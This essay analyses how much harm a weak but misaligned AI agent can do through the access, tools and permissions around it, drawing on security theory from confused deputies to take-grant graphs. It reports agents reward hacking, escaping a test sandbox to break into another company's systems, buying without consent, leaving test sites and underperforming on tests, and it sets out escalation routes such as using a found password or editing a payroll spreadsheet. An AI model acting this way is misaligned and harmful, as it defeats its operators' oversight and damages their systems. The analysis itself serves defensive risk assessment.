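# How much harm a weak but misaligned AI agent can do through its surroundings

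## Skill, access and aims: what the question is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model not only answers questions but also takes actions, such as opening files, sending messages and running other programs. How much harm it can do depends on the model's skill and on what it can reach, including passwords, payment cards and colleagues who act on its requests. Developers measure the skill. If it stays below the level their own rules treat as dangerous, they can argue for releasing the model because it is not skilled enough to do serious damage, whatever it might try. That argument leaves out the agent's surroundings, and people now use agents in many different settings.

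### What an agent is

People disagreed for years about what "agent" meant. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025), who had gathered 211 definitions from people on Twitter, adopted a short one: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any action that other software can carry out at the model's request, such as searching the web, reading a calendar or typing a command into a terminal (the text window through which administrators control a computer). The model produces only text. When it writes a request in the right form, a surrounding program called the harness carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request. The loop runs until the model reports that the task is complete or the loop hits a limit. Willison considered specifying that the goal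 must come from a user, but decided against it because some agents already get their goals from other agents.

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, and files the claim. If the expense system then flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may notice that it does not know the cap and ask whether it should look up the company's policy before trying again. The agent chooses this step without a script, which is the practical difference between an agent and older kinds of automation. Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the harness with its instructions and limits, the tools, and the environment, which covers where the agent runs and which files and systems it can access. Without tools,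 the model in the example could read the receipts but could not file the claim.

### What misalignment means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international panel of experts, defines misalignment as a propensity for behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A misaligned agent here is an AI system that takes actions and pursues something its operators do not want. Its aim is whatever its actions keep tending towards, so "aim" and "pursue" describe behaviour and imply nothing about inner experience.

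An agent can be misaligned without having a hidden plan. Its goal may only roughly match what its designers had in mind. It may also have learned the wrong lesson from training. In an experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A third source of misalignment, reward hacking, matters most for what follows. A model hacks its reward when it finds a shortcut that scores well without achieving the intended result. For example, a programming agent that has to make some failing tests pass might delete the tests.

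OpenAI disclosed a much larger one on 21 July 2026. Models undergoing an internal test of their hacking skill escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes no motive beyond getting a good score. The episode is evidence of how ordinary a harmful aim can be, but because these models were very skilled, it doesn't show what a weak model could do.

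The line between misalignment and plain error is blurry but useful. An agent that mistypes a folder name and deletes the wrong files has made an error. If it instead deletes files because their absence makes its task look complete, it is pursuing an aim and will probably do the same again, perhaps by another route if somebody blocks the first. The owner of the files suffers the same loss either way, but the distinction affects what to expect next and whether fixing the single mistake helps.

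Misalignment is also distinct from danger. CSIS points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, as when it obediently helps a criminal, and that a model can break a rule while trying to be helpful and harm nobody.

### How researchers measure skill, and what "weak" means

Capability means what a model can do when it tries. Researchers measure it by counting successes on set tasks, but this can understate capability, because in some experiments models have scored lower than usual after being told that high scores would restrict their deployment.

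Terminal-Bench 2.1 is one of the more telling measures of agents' skill. It consists of 89 command-line tasks that involve configuring systems, repairing code, processing data and keeping services running. Only four of them count as easy. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports that the best frontier systems (the frontier being the most capable models at a given time) complete 87.4% of the tasks, while the strongest small models, those that fit on a consumer device, complete 28.8%. The gap is wide and, at first glance, reassuring.

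The gap between the small models and the stronger one narrows when the small models get more than one try. Suvarna and colleagues ran each model 32 times on every task, each time in a fresh copy of the environment, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. Tmax-9B, which has nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), solved 31.5% of tasks on a single attempt and 61.8% over 32. GLM-5.2, the much stronger model in the comparison, solved 62.3% on a single attempt. So the small model can do a good part of the tasks it fails on a single attempt, but not reliably.

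The same experiment also found weaknesses in small models that repeated attempts did not fix. Small models were worse at recognising which of their attempts had worked, and were far too confident beforehand. On a task involving login tokens, the small model Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success and then failed all 32 attempts. On another task, it succeeded once in 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes.

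How far these results apply to harm outside the laboratory depends on the target. An agent attacking a real company can't start again on a fresh copy 32 times, and failed attempts can trigger alarms or lock an account. But an agent that is bad at judging its own work doesn't need to judge it when the target shows whether an attempt succeeded, as a login page does by accepting or rejecting a password. Overconfidence is also a risk in an agent with permission to delete data, because it may go ahead where a stronger model might have stopped to check.

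What counts as "weak" also changes over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with the best models available only as a paid service. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index Raschka used, with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. A model that is behind the leaders in December 2026 may therefore match the best one on public sale in early September, or in June.

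Kimi and Ergo are large systems, but fairly capable models also run on home computers. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B as a free download in August 2026. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *阿里开源Qwen3.8-27B，270亿参数模型编程能力超越Qwen3.7-Plus* (2026), gives its score as 73.0 on a test of coding through a terminal, up from 63.4 for its predecessor, and 33.4 on a test of professional office work, up from 21.8. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, ran a 17-gigabyte version on a laptop. It was slow, and on its default setting took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle. Slowness is only a modest protection, however, because an agent can work overnight. Epoch AI estimated earlier that a single gaming graphics card could run models equal to the frontier of six to twelve months before. It warned that the true lag may be longer, because developers of small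 models tend to tune them to particular benchmarks.

Even if we allow generously for such tuning, a model well behind the frontier can use a terminal, read the documents it finds and try a password that one of them contains. These tasks are all much easier than the hardest ones in Terminal-Bench.

A model can be "weak" in two senses. It can be less capable than its rivals, as measured by the lag in days, or it can be below a capability threshold, the level of skill at which the developer's own rules would call it dangerous. A model three months behind its rivals might be above or below such a threshold. The safety argument depends entirely on the second sense, although the first often makes it seem more plausible.

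### Three things that harm depends on

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three factors behind loss of control, the extreme case in which AI systems escape human control and people can regain it only through enormous effort or sacrifice, if at all. The systems must have sufficient capabilities, they must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have, or can gain, the access to cause harm. These factors can be shortened to skill, aims and access, and they apply equally well to smaller harms, such as the loss of a database.

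The effect of access alone is easiest to see by comparing one assistant in three jobs. In each job, the same model has the same fault. It treats a task as done once the task looks done, and it removes whatever stops the task from looking done.

In the first job, the assistant can only read its owner's calendar. The owner asks for a free afternoon, and the assistant, finding none, leaves an appointment out of its summary, so the owner misses it. If the summary goes to other people, it might reveal a private appointment. It is hard to think of much worse harm the assistant could do with only this access.

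In the second job, the same assistant administers a company's servers. When asked to get rid of a warning that a disk is nearly full, it deletes the largest files, which are the customer database and the backups, and the warning disappears. The company may not survive this, even though deleting the files took no more skill than summarizing the calendar.

In the third job, the agent controls a payment account and has instructions to bring the number of overdue invoices to zero. It pays all of them, including the disputed ones and a fraudulent one. The most damage it can do depends on the account balance, or the spending cap if someone set one, and on how soon someone checks the payments.

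Skill and aims stayed fixed throughout, but the worst outcome went from a missed meeting to the possible end of a business. Access determines how bad a failure can be, while the model's aims and competence matter more for how often failures happen.

Other publications make similar comparisons. Anthropic observes that an agent on a corporate laptop has different data and stakes than the same agent on a personal phone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to start new machines or copy a model's parameters elsewhere, while a customer-service chatbot has none. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) conclude more generally that identical models can carry different risks, and that broad access combined with poor oversight can give a limited model substantial influence.

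Skill becomes relevant when an agent lacks the access that a given harm requires. A highly skilled model in the calendar job might find a way from the calendar to the servers, while a poor one probably would not. Skill and access can therefore partly substitute for each other, since a skilled agent can gain access that nobody granted, and an agent that already has access doesn't need that skill. The central dispute is over how far this substitution goes.

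### Two opposed claims

The first claim, known as the inability argument, is that a model whose skill is below the danger level is safe whatever its aims. Developers can test skill before release, whereas aims are hard to inspect and developers cannot check every place where customers will run a model. The argument is also plausible for the most extreme harms, because escaping all human control would require many advanced abilities, including evading oversight, carrying out long plans and defeating people's countermeasures. If such harm requires all three factors in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing one is enough to prevent it.

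The second claim is that nobody can know whether a weak and misaligned model is safe without looking at where it runs. Because present knowledge of capabilities and propensities is limited, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what lies outside the model: the setting, the resources it offers and what the agent is authorised to do with them. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an autonomous system's potential for consequential action as a function of capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. They leave the function unspecified because nobody has the measurements, and they do not assume that every factor must be high for the potential to be high.

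Surroundings can also make a strong model harmless, so the second claim is not a reason for alarm. CSIS gives the example of a model that can explain uranium enrichment but has no centrifuges.

Let H(s, a) be the worst outcome that an agent with skill s and access a could bring about if its aims were as bad as possible. The first claim is that there is some skill level s\* below which H(s, a) stays tolerable for every a that people are likely to supply. The second is that H varies so much with a that measuring s alone cannot establish any such level. Whether the first claim holds depends largely on which outcomes count as tolerable and what access people are likely to supply. Someone concerned only with human extinction can accept it and still expect weak agents to wreck companies. If a wrecked company also counts as intolerable, judging the claim requires knowing what access companies actually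 give their agents and how little skill it takes to misuse that access.

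## What the surroundings supply: affordances, permissions and deployment context

"Access" covers several decisions made by different people. One person connects an agent to the company's email server, another instructs it not to email customers, and a third decides to use it in a hospital pharmacy rather than a shoe shop. Researchers have separate terms for these decisions, and the differences between them affect how much harm a weak agent can do.

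### Three terms

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, define affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" that an AI system has available. Examples include internet access, a terminal, an email account, a payment card and a connection to another AI system. An affordance doesn't have to be built for the agent, so an unlocked database on the same network counts even if everyone at the company has forgotten about it.

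A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in some way. In an example from Stix and colleagues, an agent can open a social media site and read the posts but has no permission to publish any. An agent may also have permission to publish but no connection to the site, and then the permission has no effect until somebody supplies the connection. This can cause harm because people forget old permissions. If an administrator connects the site a year later just so that the agent can read it, the agent may also become able to publish, under a permission that nobody remembers granting.

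A system's deployment context is what it is used for and the environment it runs in. Stix and colleagues compare two systems in the same military environment, one that transcribes archive documents and one that helps select targets. They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there could do severe harm, and if complexity and lack of time make the malfunction likely to spread before anyone can respond. Their candidates for high-stakes contexts are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research.

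### Where the terms are hard to apply

Suppose an agent's email tool can send messages, but the agent is instructed only to write drafts. Whether it can still send depends on how the operator enforces the ban. If the mail server rejects every message from the agent's account, the agent can't send anything, whatever its goals. If the ban is only a sentence in its instructions, the agent still has the affordance, and the ban works only if the model obeys, which is in doubt when the agent is misaligned. Stix and colleagues describe a permission both as what a system is authorised to do and as what its developers have enabled it to do, and in this second case the agent is enabled to send but not authorised to. They mention a real case in which a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option. Operator still had the means to pay, and it made a purchase even though OpenAI had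 trained it to ask for consent before irreversible actions.

Even an enforced permission can be wider than it looks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, distinguishes the action that a model selects from the permission that the system exercises as a result. A single click can confirm a destructive operation. An operator who thinks in terms of tasks, such as tidying the inbox, may have given the agent permission to do everything that the logged-in account can do.

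An agent may also have permission to use tools it never needs. A scheduling agent, for example, might be allowed to delete shared folders, which no scheduling task requires. Tests of how well it schedules meetings won't reveal this permission, because the agent does equally well without it. The permission starts to matter when the agent pursues something its operators don't want. It would be removed under the principle of least privilege, the old security rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Stix and colleagues recommend the rule but acknowledge that restrictions also make a system less useful, and they expect economic pressure against them. The rule is also harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program, because people choose agents partly for their ability to take steps that nobody planned.

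The hardest case is a password in a file that the agent is permitted to read, when nobody has authorised the agent to use the database that the password opens. The database accepts the password from anyone. If the agent uses it, that is escalation, meaning that the agent uses access it has to gain access it was not given. But the definitions don't make clear whether the database was among the agent's affordances before it read the file. The agent couldn't open the database yet, but it could do so in two ordinary steps, by reading the file and entering the password.

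Operators can overlook an open internet connection as easily as a password. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested agents on copies of popular websites. On the copy of Reddit, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B went to outside websites, including the real Reddit, in 40% of its runs. Leaving the test site took little skill, and the model did it despite performing poorly on its assigned tasks.

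### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, an earlier Apollo Research paper by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, offers a way to handle the password case. It distinguishes three senses of "capability", depending on which affordances the system is assumed to have.

- **Absolute capabilities** are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it could obtain them. A chatbot in storage, with no computer running it, is still absolutely capable of conversation.
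- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do "right now", with the affordances it has in its present environment. A model that would know how to browse the web, but has no internet connection, is not contextually capable of browsing.
- **Reachable capabilities** are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with affordances that it could eventually make available to itself from where it is. The paper's example is a model like GPT-4 that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, and so can find an online calculator.

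Suppose an agent sorts invoices for a small firm. It has access to a shared folder and a terminal on the firm's network. The model behind it can write programs, query databases and fill in web forms. The folder holds a former employee's notes, which include the password to the payroll system.

The agent's absolute capabilities include changing the bank account the firm pays somebody's salary into, because it could do this if someone gave it access to the payroll system. They also include booking flights and running a web shop, which have no bearing on this firm. Its contextual capabilities are narrower. It can read, rename and delete files in the folder and run programs in the terminal, but it can't change the salary account because it currently has no access to payroll. Changing the account is still a reachable capability, because the agent can read the notes and log in.

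If somebody deletes the notes, the salary account drops out of the reachable set, but the agent's absolute capabilities stay the same. If the firm then switches to a much more skilled model, the account may become reachable again, because that model might find another way in. If the firm shuts the agent down, the agent has no contextual or reachable capabilities, but its absolute capabilities are unchanged.

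Sharkey and colleagues give their definitions in words, but it helps to put them in symbols. Let C(A) be everything a system can do with a set of affordances A, and let G(A) be the further affordances it could gain by doing those things. If the system starts with A₀, then

A₁ = A₀ ∪ G(A₀), A₂ = A₁ ∪ G(A₁), and so on.

The contextual capabilities are C(A₀). The reachable ones are C(A\*), where A\* is the set of affordances the agent has once further steps add nothing new. For the invoice agent, A₀ is the folder and the terminal, A₁ adds the payroll system, and A₂ adds anything the agent can reach through the payroll system. Skill affects both C and G. The formula can overstate what the agent can reach, because it ignores what the agent can lose by trying. A failed login can lock an account, and using one affordance can mean losing another.

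When G(A₀) adds nothing, contextual and reachable capabilities are the same, and a list of what the system can do on its first day stays correct. This is roughly true of a conventional program with a fixed set of functions. But when an agent spends hours reading files and messages, any of them may contain something that makes the list out of date. Its reachable capabilities therefore limit the harm it can do, and an operator who checks only its contextual capabilities will underestimate that harm.

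Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a very capable system whose only contact with the outside world is a terminal for talking to researchers. It might persuade them to give it internet access, so its reachable capabilities are dangerously large even though its contextual ones are small. Persuading them would take a lot of skill, far more than using a password left in a shared folder. The surroundings determine how hard each step is, and a weak agent stops at the first step that is too hard for it.

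The distinction also affects how to read a test score. Every test comes with its own affordances, so a score reflects what the model could do in the test environment. Sharkey and colleagues warn that behavioural tests can show that a system has a capability but can't conclusively show that it lacks one. For example, a model that fails every test of breaking into a locked system might still get into one if it has read the password.

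### How much skill a password demands

Song and colleagues measured something close to this, called empowerment, which is the degree to which an agent's actions determine what happens later. They calculate it as the average of I(a; s\* | s), where s is the present state, a is the agent's action and s\* is the state a random number of steps later. I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing the action improves prediction of the later state, measured in bits. If the action makes no difference to the future, the value is zero.

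In one experiment, a website for administering a shop was altered so that agents no longer started out logged in. An agent had to find the username and password on a hidden page and type them in before starting its task. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, managed this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. Without that memory it failed to log in, as did the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The estimated mutual information averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, but the estimate can.) Most of the clear difference came from the password. The difference for the username alone was not statistically significant, perhaps because a correct username doesn't give access without the password.

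The assignment included logging in, so the experiment shows how much skill that step takes, not whether an agent would take it uninvited. The step required some skill, but not much. I find it most telling that the same model went from failure to success in three runs out of four because of one step of memory. Whoever sets up the agent can add that memory without retraining the model.

### The tools on offer

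Data on published tools can partly show how often agents have affordances that can change things. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) counted the tools that programmers have published for agents. Most large agent developers support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools through it. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that mention MCP servers and added the entries in Smithery, a registry of them, which produced 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates, projects that no user had starred, and entries that were documentation or unrelated code. The remaining 19,388 servers offered 177,436 tools, dating from November 2024 to February 2026.

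A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. As a check, fourteen people each labelled 100 tools, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time.

| Kind of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
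|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searching for event tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Working through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Sending cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Programmers publish more tools that read than tools that act, but the action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the period. Among tools from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. Stein attributes the shift mainly to general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. The consequences of these affordances are also the hardest to list in advance. The risks of a tool for transferring cryptocurrency are clear, whereas a browser can fetch a file the agent needs or malware.

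Most action tools are for medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. Stein judged the stakes by matching tools to occupations and using a US survey in which workers rated the impact of their decisions. Finance is the exception, with more action tools than its high stakes would suggest. The number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Medical tools are further from critical decisions, processing images but not authorising prescriptions.

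The trend in the download figures is probably more reliable than the exact level. The figures cover only 3,854 of the servers, and they count installations, not uses. Stein treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server, which gives extra weight to servers that bundle many tools. The figures also leave out tools that companies build for themselves. Software and IT servers account for 90% of downloads, so the figures mostly describe programmers, some of whom may only be trying out the tools.

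A download also doesn't show what permissions the tool is given, since the person who installs it may insist on approving each use. Stein cites a survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% limited how many steps their agents could take before a person intervened, typically to ten or fewer. Such a limit restrains long plans, but it would do less to stop the invoice agent, which needs only a few steps to read the notes and log in.

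### Whether "affordance" is just another word for capability

A sceptic could reply that this only renames capability. An agent with a payment tool can pay and an agent without one can't, so the tool is part of what the agent can do, and a thorough test of the whole agent would cover it. Some of the literature does use the words this way. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a risk framework from Singapore, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) use "capabilities" for the actions that an agent can carry out on its own with its tools and resources, including business transactions and internet access. Sharkey and colleagues would call these contextual capabilities. Khoo and colleagues even count the language model among the affordances, because it is one of the agent's components.

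The objection is about more than wording, because what an affordance offers depends on the agent using it. A terminal is useless to a model that can't write commands, and the hidden login page helped GPT-4o with memory but not GPT-4o-mini. *AI Safeguards as Affordance Modulation* similarly treats safeguards as properties of the relationship between models, agents and environments, not of models alone. The boundary between a system and its surroundings is also partly a choice. Sharkey and colleagues count a system's standing instructions as part of the system, so a software manual in those instructions adds to its absolute capabilities. The same manual in a folder is part of the surroundings until the agent reads it.

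Different people determine a model's skill and its affordances, at different times, and either can change without the other. A developer determines most of a model's skill in training, before anyone knows where customers will use it. Chen and colleagues place the connection of tools and permissions in a separate deployment stage after training. The firm with the invoice agent can't make the model worse at using databases, but it can delete the notes in a minute. It can just as quickly increase the possible harm by connecting the agent to the firm's bank, which wouldn't change the developer's test results. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn what affordances users have added. Nobody decided to give the invoice agent access to the payroll system, so no account of its capabilities would have included that access.

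The glossary of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, also lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as different things to measure. It counts the same model with access to different tools as different versions. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must look beyond capabilities for sources of risk, and gives the degree of human oversight as an example of an affordance. But CSET also says that the tiers developers use to decide whether a risk is acceptable must be based on model capabilities. A developer could therefore consider affordances when identifying risks and still base the final decision on capabilities.

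Capabilities and affordances become harder to separate as models improve. Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capabilities and affordances "orthogonal", meaning that either can vary without the other, but expect them to become correlated in very capable systems, because thieves are more likely to steal such systems and the systems might manage to copy themselves elsewhere. Tool-making also links the two. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and in 62% in February 2026. Most of this is programmers working with coding agents, not agents equipping themselves, but an agent that programs well and has a terminal can write a tool that nobody gave it, so taking one tool away from it achieves less. A weak agent depends more on the tools, passwords and open connections that people have left within its reach.

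## Acting through others: why a list of permissions understates what an agent can do

Suppose the small firm deletes the former employee's notes, so the invoice agent can no longer find the payroll password. Every Friday, a program copies any changes from a spreadsheet of staff details in the shared folder into the payroll system. The agent has permission to edit that spreadsheet, so it can change the bank account that receives somebody's salary without logging in to payroll, and a list of its permissions wouldn't mention payroll.

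In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions from its authority. Its permissions determine what it may do to things it can access directly. Its authority covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he has the authority to read the file but still no permission. His authority depends partly on Alice's permissions and partly on what she chooses to do, so nobody can work it out from his permissions alone.

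### The confused deputy

The best-known example of this problem is a story that Norm Hardy tells in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and calls nearly true. It took place in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. They could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output, which programmers use to find mistakes.

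Tymshare's staff wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT. This file was in SYSX, the compiler's own directory. To let the compiler write to STAT, the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory.

The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing, and the operating system did so because the compiler's licence covered everything in SYSX. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

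The customer had no right to change the billing records, and needed no skill beyond typing a file name. The compiler and the operating system both worked as their programmers had intended. Hardy argues that the code for debugging output was originally correct and became wrong when the staff added the licence. To notice this, the staff would have had to check every case in which the compiler wrote a file.

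Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fail. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to SYSX. It could refuse to write to BILL, but then somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare eventually added a command that let a program specify whether it was using its own rights or the customer's. That would have protected BILL, but some programs needed more than two sources of rights, and the company also had kinds of rights other than file access.

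The problem arose because the compiler had rights from two sources and no way to specify which to use. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call any program that has to manage rights from several sources a deputy. A confused deputy is one that has been manipulated into using those rights inappropriately. They describe such cases as a common class of security incident, including on the web.

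Hardy's own solution replaces file names with a kind of ticket, which both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would hold one ticket for STAT, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to change BILL would have no ticket to supply. (Security researchers call these tickets "capabilities", which has nothing to do with the skill of an AI model.)

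The firm's Friday program is a deputy too. It is allowed to change payroll, and it takes its instructions from a spreadsheet that other programs can edit. It doesn't check that whoever edited a row was allowed to change a salary account.

### Ambient authority and least privilege

The operating system applied the compiler's licence to BILL automatically. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to doors without keys, which open by themselves when someone entitled to enter walks up.

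On most personal computers, a program usually runs with all the rights of the person who started it. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which only needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file, but could also search that person's email for something to sell. They also compare two standard commands that can copy a file. One receives the names of two files, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. The other receives the two files already opened, so it could make the same copy with no other access.

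An agent that works in an employee's logged-in account has ambient authority over everything the account can open. This particularly helps a weak agent, because it can open a file just by naming it, without finding a password or working out which permission applies.

The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), recommended this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also gives privileged programs fewer ways to affect one another and leaves fewer programs to check after somebody misuses a right.

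If Tymshare's staff had followed least privilege and let the compiler write only to STAT, the operating system would have refused to open BILL, and the billing records would have survived. A customer could still have named STAT as the output file and overwritten the statistics. Giving a deputy fewer rights limits the damage it can do, but someone can still misdirect the rights it keeps.

Miller and Shapiro point out that "least privilege" could mean least permission or least authority, and that the two differ enormously. If the invoice agent needs to edit the staff spreadsheet for its work, its permissions may already be minimal. But its authority still extends to payroll, and the firm can reduce that authority only by changing the Friday program or what the program reads.

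### Predicting who can gain a right

Permissions also change over time. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the difficulty by asking whether there is any way a user called O'Hara could access a certain file. To answer, somebody would have to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of people with access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on.

A year later, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, made this kind of question precise. They represent a computer system as a table, called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, meaning a user or a running program. Each column is an object, such as a file, and subjects have columns as well. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. In one of their examples, Sam creates two files, lets Joe run the first and lets Joe read the second. Without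 the empty columns for Sam and Joe themselves, the table is then:

| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

The table changes only through commands. A command first checks that certain rights are in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a fixed series of basic operations, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, the command that let Joe read Data first checks that Sam owns Data.

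Harrison and colleagues ask whether, given a starting table, a set of commands and a right r, any sequence of those commands can put r into a cell that did not already contain it. If no sequence can, the starting table is "safe" for r, a much narrower meaning of "safe" than the one in debates about AI. Because an owner can always give rights away, they suggest first removing from the table any subjects one trusts not to do so.

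They proved that no general procedure can answer this question for every system. The proof uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, according to fixed instructions. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build a protection system that imitates any such machine:

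1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. If a cell contains the symbol X, its subject has a right called X over itself.
3. The subject for the cell that the machine is currently reading also has a right over itself named after the machine's current state, such as q.
4. Each instruction becomes a command. Take the instruction "in state q, reading X, write Y, move left and enter state p". The matching command checks for q and X, deletes both, enters Y in their place and enters p for the subject on the left.
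5. When the machine moves beyond the part of the tape it has used, a command creates a new subject.

At most one command can apply at any time, so the table follows the machine exactly. The right named after the final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could decide every safety question could therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, and no procedure can do that for all machines.

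Allowing a different procedure for each system doesn't solve the problem either. Harrison and colleagues describe how to construct a single protection system whose safety question no procedure can answer for every starting table. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, the question is also undecidable for monotonic systems, in which commands can add rights but never remove them.

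Some restrictions make the question answerable. One is to let each command perform only a single basic operation, although Harrison and colleagues admit that such systems are not very realistic. Another is to forbid commands from creating anything new, but the time needed to find the answer then probably grows exponentially with the size of the table. This second case matters because every real computer has limited storage. Its safety question can always be answered in principle, but finding the answer may take too long to be useful.

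Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, but its main theorem still stands. One error was in a proof about how hard the single-operation case is, which they corrected. The other was in the method for turning a question about one particular object into the general question. They replaced that method, and the question about a particular object is also undecidable.

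### A model in which the question is easy to answer

The difficulty comes from allowing any set of commands. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, worked with the take-grant model, which has one small, fixed set. The model represents a system as a graph of points and arrows. Some points are subjects, which can act, and the others are passive objects. An arrow from x to y is labelled with the rights that x has over y. These include ordinary rights such as reading and writing, and two special ones called take and grant. Bishop, in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (1988), sets out four rules for changing the graph:

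- **Take:** if x has the take right over y, x can copy to itself any right that y has over something else.
- **Grant:** if x has the grant right over y, x can give y a copy of any right that x has over something else.
- **Create:** x can create a new point and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can delete any of its own rights over y.

Only a subject can apply a rule. x can ever gain a given right over y only if, in the starting graph, some point already has that right and a suitable chain of take and grant arrows connects that point to x. If two subjects have a take or grant arrow between them, rights can pass in both directions as long as both subjects cooperate. When a chain passes through passive objects, the directions of the arrows matter. For example, if one subject has the grant right over an object and another has the take right over it, the first can give the object rights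 that the second then takes.

A computer can therefore answer the question by searching the starting graph for such chains, without trying out sequences of commands. The search time is proportional to the number of points and arrows. Bishop notes that this holds even if subjects can create an unlimited number of new objects.

### A worked example

Consider a graph with five points. A is an AI agent and P is a program that hands out rights on request. Both are subjects. The other three points are passive. N is a tray in which P can leave rights for others to collect, K is a store of keys, and D is the ledger from which a company makes its payments. The graph starts with four arrows:

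- A → N: take
- P → N: grant
- P → K: take
- K → D: write

A's only right is to take whatever rights N has, and at the start N has none. Somebody who reviewed A's permissions would find access to an empty tray. Three steps change this:

| Step | Subject that acts | What it does | New arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Takes the right to write to D from K | P → D: write |
| 2 | P | Grants that right to N | N → D: write |
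| 3 | A | Takes that right from N | A → D: write |

A can now change the ledger, and every step followed the rules. If the company removes any one of the four original arrows before step 1, A can never gain the right to write to D. Only one of these arrows belongs to A, so a review of A's permissions would miss the other three.

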